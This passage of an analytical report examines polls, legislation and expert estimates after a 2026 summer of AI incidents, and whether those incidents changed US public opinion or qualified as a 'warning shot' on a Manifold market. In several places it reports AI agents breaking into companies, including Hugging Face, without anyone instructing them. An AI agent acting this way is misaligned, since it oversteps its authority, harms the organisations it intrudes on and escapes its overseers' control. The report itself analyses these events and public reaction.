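The summer's incidents do not account for all of the recent government action on AI. Illinois signed its AI law before OpenAI's disclosure. Axios reported that the FTC inquiry also began before OpenAI revealed its part in the break-in, though an official confirmed the inquiry only on 30 September. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would require audits and incident reports, grew out of a draft its sponsors had released in June. One of those sponsors, Jay Obernolte, had joined Lieu in April to introduce a package of more than 20 earlier AI proposals.

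The incidents may still have changed what these efforts achieved. By November, Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act to expand its incident reports and add audits of AI systems that help build new models. Her version would also let states keep stricter laws, while the original would have stopped them from adding certain new requirements. Her Republican co-author had not accepted the changes. The Democrats' election victory may also have contributed to the stronger draft.

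The election is weak evidence of how much voters fear an AI disaster. In an exit poll that Crowell & Moring cite, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the question combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose because of noise and electricity costs. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. Wiblin thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the result.

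People in the AI field may also have been ready to speak out before Coxon did. In his newsletter *AI 185 Preference Cascade*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that more and more people were already admitting that AI might kill everyone, and that Coxon's resignation turned "that cascade into an avalanche". In a preference cascade, people start voicing an opinion they had kept private once they hear others voice it. If Mowshowitz is right, Coxon's post mostly revealed existing worry, and another prominent resignation might have had the same effect a few months later.

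### Public opinion before the break-ins

Americans were already worried about AI before the summer. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports Pew Research Center surveys on whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people feel more concerned or more excited.

| Year | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 18% |
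| 2022 | 38% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 9% |

The only large rise in concern about AI came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT became popular. No accident prompted the rise, and it had not faded three years later. Among adults under 30, concern kept rising, from 39% in 2024 to 55% in June 2026, and more of them also expected AI to destroy jobs.

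Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports a more recent change. In research by Bentley University and Gallup, nearly 40% of adults thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Semafor published the article eight days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, so most of that year had passed before the public knew about it.

People may think AI could end humanity and still pay little attention to it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) discusses a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all the voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical for people until it affects their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly.

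### Public opinion afterwards

General attitudes to AI hardly changed in the polls that repeated a question. The news agency Reuters and the polling company Ipsos asked people whether AI was having a negative effect on society. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 36% said yes in August and 39% in the poll that ended on 20 September. That was the highest figure since the question began in March, but chance could explain the increase. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If the August poll was about the same size, the standard error of the difference is

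√(0.36 × 0.64 / 1,277 + 0.39 × 0.61 / 1,277) ≈ 1.9 percentage points

Two polls of this size could therefore easily differ by up to about 3.8 points even if nobody had changed their mind. The comparison also begins after the break-in at Hugging Face, so it can only measure the effect of later events, such as Coxon's resignation.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 53% of Americans in September expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, a share little changed since March. Opinion on nuclear power changed much more in the weeks after Three Mile Island.

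The incidents may still have affected opinion. Someone who already disliked AI could become much more frightened of it without changing their answer, and a question about daily life may not capture worry about human survival. Pollsters worded their questions about survival very differently, which makes it hard to compare results from before and after the summer.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Answer | Share |
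|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | Late May to early June | AI is likely to cause human extinction | 27% |
| Politico | Mid-September | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, or there is a significant risk of it | 37% |
| Quinnipiac | September | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| ABC News and the Washington Post | October | The growth of AI brings a high risk of human extinction | 33% |

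The Politico figures come from The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). Another 26% in that poll chose "moderate risk", so the total could be 37% or 63%, depending on whether they are counted. The rise from 27% in June to 33% in October might reflect real alarm, but the June poll covered only registered voters and used a different question.

Since 2023, YouGov has asked Americans how concerned they are about AI ending the human race. That year, 46% were very or somewhat concerned. From 2023 to September 2026, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but went from 45% to 44% among conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. At least some of the overall rise came before the incidents, since YouGov (2025) had found concern rising between March 2025 and a later poll that year.

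The president's position may have discouraged Republicans from worrying, as one would expect from the research on party loyalty. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes an Associated Press poll in which about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks very serious. But in the Politico poll, the same share on each side, 17%, thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

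In the Reuters poll, 55% said it would be good for AI companies to slow down, and 13% said it would be bad. Quinnipiac found that 86% supported mandatory independent safety standards even if they delayed AI. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow development rather than stop it. These results suggest that a testing law would have more public support than a permanent halt.

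People's fears also centred on dangers they could easily picture. In October, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computers, more than twice as many as saw a high risk of extinction. Quinnipiac found that 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting by themselves. This suggests that many people had not learned the lesson that alarmed researchers most over the summer, when agents broke into companies without anyone telling them to.

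LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* describes a September poll in which almost one in four British adults said the warnings had led them to use AI less or give it up. Most of them had only cut down. This is weaker evidence than the flood-insurance records, since people may not have done what they told the pollster.

It's too early to say how long the concern will last. Many of these polls took place within two weeks of Coxon's resignation, when news coverage of it was heavy. Polls in early 2027 that repeat the September questions would be the first good test of whether concern about AI fades and then returns, as opposition to nuclear power did after Three Mile Island.

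### Whether experts changed their estimates

Many people learned in September that AI researchers estimate the chance of human extinction, but most of these estimates were not new. Axios notes that influential people in AI had given figures like Hubinger's for years. Amodei had spoken in 2025 of a 25% chance that things would go very badly, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI causes extinction at 10% to 20%.

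Hinton has also said that anyone who gives such a figure is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. If so, an expert might become noticeably more worried and still give the same vague range. Some estimates also refer only to extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control.

The public statements from September therefore can't show how much the evidence from the break-ins changed risk estimates. Hubinger's figure would be much more useful if he had also given an estimate for the same outcome in June. Experts who had long expected AI agents to break rules in this way would also have had little reason to change their estimates. A change in a sceptic's estimate would be more informative, because the sceptics in the 2023 study expected to learn most from real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour.

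### The Manifold question about a warning shot

On Manifold, a forecasting site where people bet play money, the market *Will there be a warning shot before October 20, 2026?* implied a 16% chance in April 2025 and 18% that December, well before the break-ins.

The question required a single event that directly caused several major AI organisations to change direction sharply and put much more effort into alignment. At least two had to be from a list of OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta AI Research, Google, Microsoft and the Chinese laboratory BAAI. An organisation could qualify by publicly calling the event a warning shot and announcing new priorities. A series of smaller events that changed attitudes gradually did not count. For unclear cases, its author promised to follow the spirit of the question.

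OpenAI is the easiest organisation to count as having sharply changed direction. It stopped work on its most capable models and cancelled a planned release, though it isn't clear how much of the effort moved to alignment. Anthropic also reacted strongly but isn't among the organisations being counted. Google and Meta signed the White House accord, and Meta delayed a model over safety and security concerns. Neither step looks like a sharp change, especially since Zuckerberg saw no need for the whole industry to slow down.

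The requirement for a single event is even harder to meet. The break-in at Hugging Face led to OpenAI's first pause, but the larger pause came after further incidents, and by then Coxon's resignation had also changed the public debate. A trader had earlier objected on similar grounds to counting the months OpenAI spent testing GPT-4 before its release, because the testing continued a gradual change and no single event had caused it. On a strict reading, the events of 2026 do not meet the criteria. Someone who treated the break-in as the start of everything that followed could argue that they came close, but would still have to name a second company on the list that had changed as much as OpenAI.
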